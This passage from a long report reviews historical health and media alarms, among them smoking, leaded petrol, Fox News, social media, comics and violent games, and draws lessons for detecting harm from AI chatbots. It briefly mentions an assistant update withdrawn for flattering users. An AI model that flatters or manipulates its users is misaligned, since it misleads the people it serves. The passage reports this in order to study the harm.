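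Some researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer before the war. The history *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits the American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey with describing the link in 1939. In the same year, F. H. Müller reported from Germany that 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men.

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) used the same approach on a larger scale. A case-control study starts with people who already have a disease and looks back at what they were exposed to, so researchers don't have to wait decades for the disease to develop. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals about their smoking, along with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who did not have cancer.

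| Men | Lung cancer patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had smoked | 647 | 622 |
| Had never smoked | 2 | 27 |

The odds of having smoked were (647 × 27)/(2 × 622), or about 14, times as high among the men with cancer as among the others. That figure depends on only 29 non-smokers, because nearly every man of that generation had smoked, so the amount the men smoked was important evidence. Among the smokers, 26.0% of the cancer patients had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

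The interviewers might have questioned lung cancer patients more closely than the rest. But 209 of the people they interviewed as lung cancer patients turned out not to have the disease, and their recorded smoking matched that of the other patients without it. Inhaling the smoke seemed to make no difference, which did not fit with smoking being a cause. Doll and Hill reported this and still concluded that smoking was an important cause. The habit had always begun before the disease, and they could not think of anything that would lead someone both to smoke and to develop cancer 20 to 50 years later.

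They then began a cohort study, which records people's habits first and follows them to see who falls ill. According to the Health Foundation, the study involved more than 34,000 male British doctors, and its first results, in 1954, showed higher mortality among smokers. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) gives later figures for annual deaths from lung cancer, which were 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smoking doctors and 2.27 per 1,000 among those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. The heavy smokers' risk was 32 times higher, but someone who knew 40 of them would, on average, see only one die of lung cancer every 11 years.

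### The campaign of doubt

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In the statement, reproduced in *TIRC Announced*, they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that the statistics could equally implicate many other aspects of modern life. They also promised to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's.

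The point about statistics was a fair challenge to a single case-control study, but it became much weaker as cohort studies found the same link and showed risk rising with the number of cigarettes smoked. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had already reviewed the research in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. The companies kept saying in public that nobody had proved smoking harmful, some until the late 1990s.

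*Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, dates general international acceptance of the risks to two reports, by the Royal College of Physicians in London in 1962 and the US Surgeon General in 1964. By then, Hill notes, 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies had found the link with lung cancer. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, about 25 years after the 1939 warnings, and the United States required warnings on packets from 1966.

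Voluntary measures continued after that. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), a 1989 planning document shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling did not work. The companies promoted these agreements partly to prevent binding rules.

### Leaded petrol: a warning in 1922

People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. In 1921 General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Needleman and Gee trace what followed in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Herbert Needleman later carried out a key study of lead in children and fought the industry over it, so their history is partly a participant's account, though it quotes many letters and official records.

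In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, General Motors' chemist Thomas Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". By the end of 1924 about a dozen workers who made the lead additive for petrol had died, some after hallucinations.

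The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, answered that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisoning. But the lack of visible poisoning after 27 months was weak evidence against a poison that builds up over years.

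An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not do so, and the companies paid for nearly all studies of the additive over the next 40 years.

### Patterson's ice and Needleman's teeth

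Most of that money went to Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist and the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes how Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and decided that it was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the second group was also exposed, he tested villagers in Mexico, but they ate from dishes that contained lead. Without an unexposed group, his comparisons could not show the full effect of lead.

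Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, noticed that lead was contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory and measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and dated layers of Greenland ice. In 1965 he argued that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors (Needleman and Gee also give a figure of 600). He said the levels Kehoe called "normal" were typical but not natural. This removed the main reason for assuming those levels were safe, though it did not prove that they did harm.

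*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (Needleman and colleagues, 1979) looked for harm from everyday levels of lead by measuring it in children's milk teeth, which store it for years. The researchers compared 58 children with high levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had obvious lead poisoning. The high-lead children scored lower on an intelligence test, and none of 39 other variables explained the difference. Among 2,146 children whose teeth the researchers analysed, teachers also reported problem behaviour more often at higher lead levels.

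Needleman and Gee put the loss at about 5 IQ points, which the industry dismissed as small. The study compared two groups of children at one time, so it measured the gap between them, not a fall in everyone's scores. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a whole population lost 5 points, the number of people per million scoring below 70 would rise from about 22,800 to 47,800, and the number scoring above 130 would fall from 22,800 to 9,800.

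One study with 158 children in its main comparison could not settle the matter. In 1988 advisers to Britain's Medical Research Council accepted that the evidence was consistent with a small effect, but said they could not conclude that ordinary urban exposure was definitely harmful. A later analysis of seven groups of children, which Needleman and Gee cite, was more convincing. It found that a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about 6 IQ points, considerably more than the loss associated with a further rise from 10 to 20.

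### Removing the lead

American regulators acted before Needleman published his study, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. General Motors planned to fit its cars with these converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. Medical officers at the Environmental Protection Agency pressed for a separate health rule, in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate lead. The agency issued the rule in 1973, and the manufacturers sued. In 1976 an appeals court upheld it, reasoning that under a precautionary law, regulators should act before harm occurs.

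*Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that between 1976 and 1980 the use of lead in petrol fell by 50% and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%, and that the two declined closely together in yearly national surveys. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000, although manufacturers had also removed lead from paint and from the solder in food cans. The United States completed its phase-out of leaded petrol in 1995, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

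The delay did widespread harm. The Nation (2000) estimated that petrol had exposed about 68 million young children to toxic amounts of lead between 1927 and 1987. Drivers could probably have had smooth engines without lead. Midgley himself had praised alcohol as a fuel that did not knock, and the 1925 conference was supposed to discuss alternatives but ended in less than seven hours without discussing them.

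### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's partner in the smoking studies, set out in 1965 what to consider before concluding that an association is causal.

| Consideration | Question |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places and by different methods? |
| Specificity | Is the link limited to particular groups or kinds of harm? |
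| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the harm? |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm (a dose-response)? |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism, given current knowledge? |
| Coherence | Does a causal explanation fit what else is known about the harm? |
| Experiment | Does the harm become less common when exposure falls? |
| Analogy | Has a similar cause had a similar effect? |

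Hill did not intend his nine viewpoints as a checklist. He wrote that none of them could prove or disprove causation and that none was indispensable. Lucas and McMichael's *Association or causation* quotes a close colleague of his who called them an "aid to thought".

The strength of the association was especially important for smoking. For a hidden factor alone to explain a ninefold difference in deaths, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and researchers would probably have noticed it. The differences between heavy and light chatbot users are far smaller. If heavy users were 1.2 times as likely to be lonely, a hidden factor only a fifth more common among them might explain it, and a recent break-up could easily be that much more common.

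Hill also thought that the evidence needed for action should depend on how much harm a mistaken action would do. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed. By the same reasoning, a company needs less evidence to reduce its assistant's flattery than a government needs to ban companion apps.

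### The "Late lessons" reports

In 2001 the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* drew 12 lessons from 14 case histories of hazards. It advised governments to admit what they do not know, look for blind spots in research, fund long-term monitoring and check how products behave in real conditions. It also advised them to remove barriers between disciplines and institutions, keep regulators independent of interested parties, and listen to local knowledge and to groups with different values. Before approving a product, they should question its claimed benefits as well as its risks and compare it with alternatives. The last lesson is to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, to avoid "paralysis by analysis".

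The leaded petrol case illustrates the lessons about monitoring, independence and alternatives especially well. But most of the histories describe hazards that proved real, so they provide little evidence about the harm done by acting on false alarms. The European Environment Agency (2013) tried to correct this in a second volume by examining cases where regulation turned out to be unnecessary, and concluded that they were rare. It is hard to know how rare, because people have more reason to write about a disaster than about a worry that faded. The second volume also included a warning that mobile phones might cause brain tumours, but later research has mostly failed to find such a link.

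### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Milk teeth preserve a record of lead exposure even when nobody planned to collect one, but AI influence leaves no measurable residue in the body. Chat logs are more detailed than teeth and more reliable than the patients' memories of smoking that Doll and Hill relied on, but companies control them and users can delete them. The logs also record only exposure, not harm. Death registers showed that lung cancer was rising before anyone knew the cause, but there is no equivalent register for harms such as lost friendships.

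AI products also change much faster. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for less than two years, so people could have used dozens of models by the time a harm that takes 20 years appears. Researchers would learn more by studying features that many models share, such as sycophancy or memory, than by following one model. Rapid change also makes a cause easier to remove. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, whereas lead from old exhaust fumes is still in the soil. The damage may be less lasting too, since most of the opinion changes in persuasion experiments faded within months, while lead's effects on the brain are mostly permanent.

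People partly choose how much they use AI, as smokers chose how much they smoked. But cancer at 60 could not have made someone start smoking at 20, whereas a lonely person can turn to a chatbot the same evening. With AI, it is therefore much harder to tell whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. However, AI researchers can often assign people to a more or less agreeable chatbot for some weeks, while Doll and Hill could not ethically have assigned people to smoke for decades.

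The hardest difference to deal with is that AI's benefits and harms come from the same conversations. Lead in the blood did children no good, so the best amount was zero. An assistant's warmth may comfort one user but keep another from calling a friend. The wellbeing app Flourish seems to have helped students who used it. More exposure does not always mean more harm, either, since people in the four-week trial grew most attached to the moderately friendly models. For most uses of AI, it is therefore more sensible to improve the design than to minimise exposure.

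### What carries over

Patterson had to examine mummies because everyone alive was already contaminated with lead. For AI, the closest equivalent is surveys and skills tests from before ChatGPT's release, and researchers who want to compare later results with them need to keep asking the same questions. Schools and workplaces that have not yet adopted an AI product can still take baseline measurements before they do.

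Independent data matter even when a company is honest. Anthropic's researchers have published unflattering findings about their own products, including evidence that AI help can impair learning, so the tobacco companies' concealment is not good evidence that AI companies are hiding something similar. But a company that voluntarily gives outside researchers access to its data can end that access when the results start to cost it money. The 1920s committee recommended further research on lead without securing funding, and the industry then supplied both the money and the experts.

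The lead case also shows why researchers should study average effects as well as severe cases. Much of the argument in 1925 concerned deaths and obvious poisoning. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, objected that the conference also needed to know about mental and physical impairment in survivors. Decades later, the greatest total loss may have been among children who never seemed ill, an example of the prevention paradox. Lawsuits about chatbots likewise draw attention to the worst cases, but averages alone can hide a model that manipulates only a few susceptible users.

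## Television, social media and false alarms about media

AI influence works through communication, while tobacco smoke and lead do physical damage, so earlier worries about television, comics, advertising, games and social media are closer comparisons. Some of those worries proved at least partly right, and others relied on weak or invented evidence.

### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

In the early 1980s the Italian businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a national television network, later called Mediaset, out of local stations. It showed soap operas, cartoons and light entertainment, and had no news until 1991. In December 1993 Berlusconi founded a political party, Forza Italia, and three months later its coalition won the national election.

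*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares places that could watch the channels early with places that got them later. Richer areas tended to get them first, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in reception caused by hills. A ridge may block the signal to one of two neighbouring towns equally far from a transmitter, and that difference has little to do with politics. Using the position and power of all 1,710 transmitters in use in 1985, they calculated with software the signal each town received and the signal it would have received without obstacles. Once they compared towns within small areas, the 1985 signal did not predict how people had voted between 1976 and 1992.

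In the 2017 working-paper version, a television signal one standard deviation stronger raised Forza Italia's share of the 1994 vote by 0.85 percentage points, while a simple comparison of towns gave 2.9 points. The effect was still about 1 point in 2008 but had vanished by 2013, when towns with early access gave about 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, another populist party. Nearly everyone could receive the channels by 1990, so these differences came from only about three extra years of access.

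The effect of Berlusconi's television channels on votes lasted for five elections, whereas most effects of chatbot persuasion fade within months. It was largest, at nearly 10 points, among people who first got the channels before the age of 10 or after 55. Durante and colleagues found that those who got the channels as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics. The older viewers stayed loyal to the channels and later watched their pro-Berlusconi news. This explanation is less certain than the effect on votes because it depends on several further causal links. If it is right, programmes that made no political argument changed votes by changing people's skills and habits, which an experiment on persuasion would not have measured.

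### Fox News and the order of channels

The conservative Fox News Channel launched in the United States in October 1996. Cable companies had little room for new channels and signed contracts at different times, so by 2000 some towns had Fox News while similar towns nearby did not. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared 9,256 towns and estimated that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. About 34% of people lived where it was available, so the midpoint of that range implies a national effect of roughly 0.19 points, or about 200,000 votes. The same calculation gives nearly 10,800 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537.

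Towns that had Fox News by 2000 had not been turning more Republican before the channel existed, and those that got it between 2000 and 2003 showed no shift before it arrived. This makes it less likely that the towns were turning Republican anyway. The effect was also smaller where more channels competed for viewers, which gives some support to the idea that rival chatbots could limit one another's influence.

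An earlier draft of the study found no effect, but it gave small towns as much weight as large ones and included more than 500 towns with unreliable data. A null result can come from poor measurement, even with thousands of observations.

Once nearly every cable system carried Fox News, researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used the channel's number instead. People watch low-numbered channels more, and Fox News often got whatever number was free when it joined a local system. Where its number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week on average, and the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher. Satellite customers in the same places, who had different channel numbers, did not watch more of it, so local taste for Fox News is an unlikely explanation.

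Martin and Yurukoglu also found that nearly 40% of the towns the 2007 study counted as lacking Fox News actually had it. Random errors like these usually make an effect look too small. But with better data, the older method gave a smaller effect than before, 0.26 to 0.36 points, so the original errors were probably not random.

Fox News's effect on voting seems to have grown. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that removing the channel would have cut the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.34 points in 2008, because its audience had grown and its coverage had become more conservative. The later figure depends heavily on their model of how viewers choose channels and change their views. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu said the swings were larger than expected but the rise in polarisation among the public was fairly modest. Ash, Galletta and colleagues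 (2024) also concluded in *From viewers to voters* that the channel moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right between 2000 and 2020.

### How long detection took

The main study of Fox News came out in a journal almost 11 years after the channel launched, and the correction took another decade. The Italian study came out more than 30 years after the exposure, although the effect on Forza Italia's vote could not have appeared before 1994. Researchers had a great advantage in both cases because governments count votes in every town and keep the results.

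The researchers also needed exposure to vary for reasons unrelated to the audience. For AI, the closest equivalent to a channel number may be the assistant preinstalled on a phone or work computer. If an employer's software contract determines which assistant its staff use, researchers could compare similar workers at different firms, as long as the firms did not choose the assistant for reasons related to the outcome.

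### The dispute about social media and teenagers

Social media resembles AI assistants more closely than television does, because it adapts to each user. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in depression and self-harm among teenagers since about 2012. Haidt presented the case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). The rise began as smartphones became common, appeared in several countries and was steepest among girls, who use social media more than boys do. Haidt and Twenge suggest that teenagers lose sleep, see their friends less and constantly compare themselves with others.

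Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists who study digital technology, doubt that technology use is strongly linked to teenagers' wellbeing. Surveys offer many ways to measure both, and a researcher can choose the combination that gives the most alarming or reassuring answer. So in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), they ran thousands of defensible analyses on surveys of 355,358 teenagers. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, and its negative link with wellbeing was slightly stronger than that of regularly eating potatoes.

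Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that combining boys with girls, and social media with television and games, had hidden the problem. Haidt puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at about 0.15 to 0.20, while the 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. For two groups of equal size, Haidt's figures are equivalent to a gap of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the 0.4%. Even the smaller gap could matter across millions of teenagers if social media caused it.

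Most of the dispute is therefore about cause. In a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book, the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers objected that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media. She added that studies following teenagers over time have mostly found small, mixed or no effects. National trends have other possible causes, and part of the American rise in recorded cases may reflect more screening and new hospital codes. Haidt replies that a teenager whose friends have all moved online loses company whether or not she joins them, so comparing individuals would miss much of the harm.

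This is a good reply, but a harm that individual comparisons cannot detect needs other evidence. The Facebook rollout and deactivation studies described earlier provide some. Both point to a small average harm, but they covered college students and adults. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist sceptical of media harms, pooled 27 experiments on social media in 2024 and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt objected that the pool mixed trials lasting weeks with much shorter ones, and that the shorter trials might capture only the discomfort of stopping.

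An average may also combine opposite effects. Li and colleagues cite a study in which social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing in some adolescents, worse wellbeing in others and little change in the rest. That study did not establish cause either. On present evidence, it seems more likely that social media does teenagers a small harm on average than none, and that it harms some more than others. It is much less certain that social media caused most of the rise in depression.

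### What the companies' own research found

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to one 2019 slide in them, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The underlying figure covered only girls who had felt bad about their bodies, 32% of whom said that Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said that Instagram helped than said that it harmed them. Both figures record what girls believed about the cause of their feelings, and those beliefs may overstate or understate Instagram's harm.

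Court filings made public in November 2025 described a more informative study. In 2020 Facebook worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a trial in which people stopped using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company ended the project and has since said that the method was flawed, for instance because participants may have expected to feel better. That objection is reasonable, since the trial lasted only a week and participants knew what they had given up. It would have justified running a better trial, or publishing the results with the objection attached, which would have let outsiders judge them five years earlier.

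### Verdicts, settlements and age limits

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The plaintiff, who was 20, had testified that she was hooked on YouTube at six and on Instagram at nine, and the jury voted 10 to 2 (Madhyamam Online, *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user*). It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Both companies have appealed.

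Later cases added little evidence about whether social media causes harm. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The next two teenagers selected for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Snap, the last defendant in the following trial, which involved two more teenagers, settled at the start of November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be costly and embarrassing, so a settlement is poor evidence about cause.

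Two large penalties against Meta in New Mexico are easy to confuse with these cases, but neither shows that social media causes depression. In March, a jury awarded $375 million over Meta's failure to protect young users from predators. In October, Meta received a $25 billion penalty, which it said it would appeal, over misleading statements about privacy and hate speech.

A civil jury decides whether a company's conduct more likely than not contributed to one person's injury. Scientists studying a population estimate how many people a product harms and by how much. Their answers can differ and both be correct. For example, detailed records might show that Instagram badly harmed one girl even if its average effect on girls was zero.

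Lawsuits can also fail when the harm is real. Suppose heavy use of a platform raises a teenager's yearly risk of depression from 10% to 13%. Among 1,000 heavy users, 130 become depressed, 30 of them because of the platform. On the statistics alone, each of the 130 would probably have become depressed anyway (the chance is 100 in 130, or 77%), so all of them could lose in court. Lawsuits are therefore badly suited to diffuse harm, even when the total harm is large.

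Governments have begun to pursue age limits for social media while scientists still disagree about its effects. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts, though one child may have several and can open another. Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for age limits in November 2025, and France's National Assembly voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026.

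Legislators passed these laws before the scientific question was settled, but the laws could help researchers answer it. Comparing Australians just under 16 with those just over it would show some of the effect of losing an account. The comparison would miss any benefit that comes from a whole class leaving together, because the two groups share friends and the younger ones soon turn 16.

### Comics, popcorn and violent games

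Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that crime and horror comics helped turn children into delinquents. A Senate subcommittee held hearings that year, and publishers adopted a strict code to avoid regulation. Many titles closed, and artists and writers lost their careers.

Wertham relied mainly on troubled children he had met in clinics. Nearly all American children read comics, so nearly all delinquents did too. If 90% of children in both groups read them, knowing that a child reads comics doesn't help predict delinquency. The sociologist Frederic Thrasher had already complained in 1949 that Wertham offered no proper comparison group. A worse problem emerged after the Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers to researchers in 2010 and Carol Tilley compared his notes with his book. In *Seducing the Innocent* (2012), she reported that he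 had changed children's ages, presented the words of several patients as one patient's, and left out other likely causes of their trouble.

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice. He claimed that popcorn sales rose by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. The news caused alarm about secret mind control, and several countries restricted the technique. But Vicary never released detailed data, and later tests did not reproduce the effect. In 1958 a Canadian broadcaster flashed "Phone now" hundreds of times during a programme, and calls did not increase. In 1962 Vicary admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and historians doubt that he ran the experiment as described.

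Later laboratory work found that hidden cues can sometimes influence a choice. In a 2006 study by Johan Karremans and colleagues, flashing the name of a soft drink made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. The effect Vicary claimed was false, although a much smaller one may exist.

The dispute about violent video games has lasted longer because both sides had real data. In many experiments, people who had just played a violent game gave an opponent louder blasts of noise than people who had played another game did. Critics pointed out that researchers had scored this test in well over a hundred ways, which made it easy to find an effect. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent games to minors, calling the effects in the evidence "minuscule".

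Better methods have narrowed the disagreement. In 2019 Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a study of about 1,000 British teenagers, with the analysis fixed in advance, and found no link between violent games and carers' reports of aggression. In a 2018 review of studies that followed children over time, Anna Prescott and colleagues found an association of about 0.08 with later physical aggression and considered it meaningful. Aaron Drummond and colleagues (2020) also reviewed studies of this kind, but found an association of about 0.06 and considered it too small to matter. The fear that games were producing killers has little support, but researchers still dispute whether they make some children slightly more aggressive. This alarm was therefore exaggerated rather than wholly false.

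### Why the alarms return

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a recurring pattern. A new technology spreads among young people, and the public links it to existing worries about them. Politicians ask scientists for answers instead of acting. The scientists start almost from scratch, with new questionnaires and little theory carried over from the previous technology, so useful results arrive slowly. By the time they do, another technology has appeared and attention moves to it. One of Orben's examples is a 1941 study that classified more than half of the children examined as severely addicted to crime stories on radio and in film.

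The pattern explains why research on media effects progresses slowly, but it cannot show that any particular worry is wrong, because a real harm would pass through the same stages. Orben also takes part in the dispute about social media, and Haidt's supporters could answer that many earlier false alarms do not make the next one false.

Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues (2007) examined 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a health or environmental risk that did not exist. They concluded that only four were false alarms, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question.

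The figure of 4 in 88 is not a reliable estimate of how many warnings are false, because Hansen and colleagues counted cases that led to regulation, and regulators presumably ignore many weak warnings. The unresolved cases could also prove true or false. Most importantly, their cases concerned hazards such as chemicals and disease, where researchers can often measure exposure and injury directly. Fears about media have a worse record, though nobody seems to have counted them in the same way.

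### What separated true alarms from false ones

| Alarm | Believable mechanism | Dose-response | Replication | Independent data | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Partly, in 1950 | Clear | Repeated success | Yes | Very large |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, a known poison | Clear only later | Success after decades | Almost none until the 1960s | Small for each child |
| Fox News | Yes | More viewing, more votes | Success by a new method | Yes | Small at first |
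| Social media and teenagers | Yes | Weak and disputed | Mixed | Partial | Small on average |
| Violent games | Yes | Weak and disputed | Mixed | Yes | Tiny or none |
| Comics | Yes | Not measured | No sound support | No | Claimed to be large |
| Hidden advertising | Yes, to the public | Not measured | Failure | No | Claimed to be large |

A believable mechanism was almost no help in distinguishing real harms from false alarms. People could easily imagine violent comics making children violent, whereas in 1950 nobody knew which substances in tobacco smoke caused cancer. People can also easily imagine AI gradually changing its users.

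Independent data and comparison groups were the best guide available at the time to whether an alarm was justified. Thrasher could identify the flaw in Wertham's reasoning without seeing Wertham's notes, and journalists could have refused to believe Vicary until he produced his figures. Doll and Hill published their counts and reported a result that did not fit their conclusion, and other teams soon supported their findings.

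Finding more harm among heavier users was useful evidence of causation only where something other than the users' own choices affected how much they used. Aggressive children, for example, may simply prefer violent games. The television studies were convincing because hills affected reception and channel numbers affected what people watched, and viewers had chosen neither. Smoking was an exception because the risk rose so steeply with the amount smoked that differences between the people who chose to smoke more or less were unlikely to explain it.

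The size of a claimed effect can mislead, whether it is large or small. Vicary claimed a much larger effect than anyone found for Fox News. But a large, immediate effect is easy to test, so failure to replicate it within a year or two is strong evidence against it. A claim that a single chatbot conversation transforms people's politics should therefore lose credibility quickly if other teams cannot reproduce the result, while a claim about years of use needs a longer test.

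Some differences became clear only in hindsight. Nobody outside Wertham's circle could have known that he had altered his cases. In 1925 the warning about everyday exposure to leaded petrol also lacked replication, independent data and a measured dose-response, so a sceptic using this table would have placed it near the comics scare. Lead was a known poison, but nobody had tested the low doses that later proved harmful. The table can sort alarms that researchers have investigated properly, but for other alarms a blank cell means only that nobody has done the research yet.
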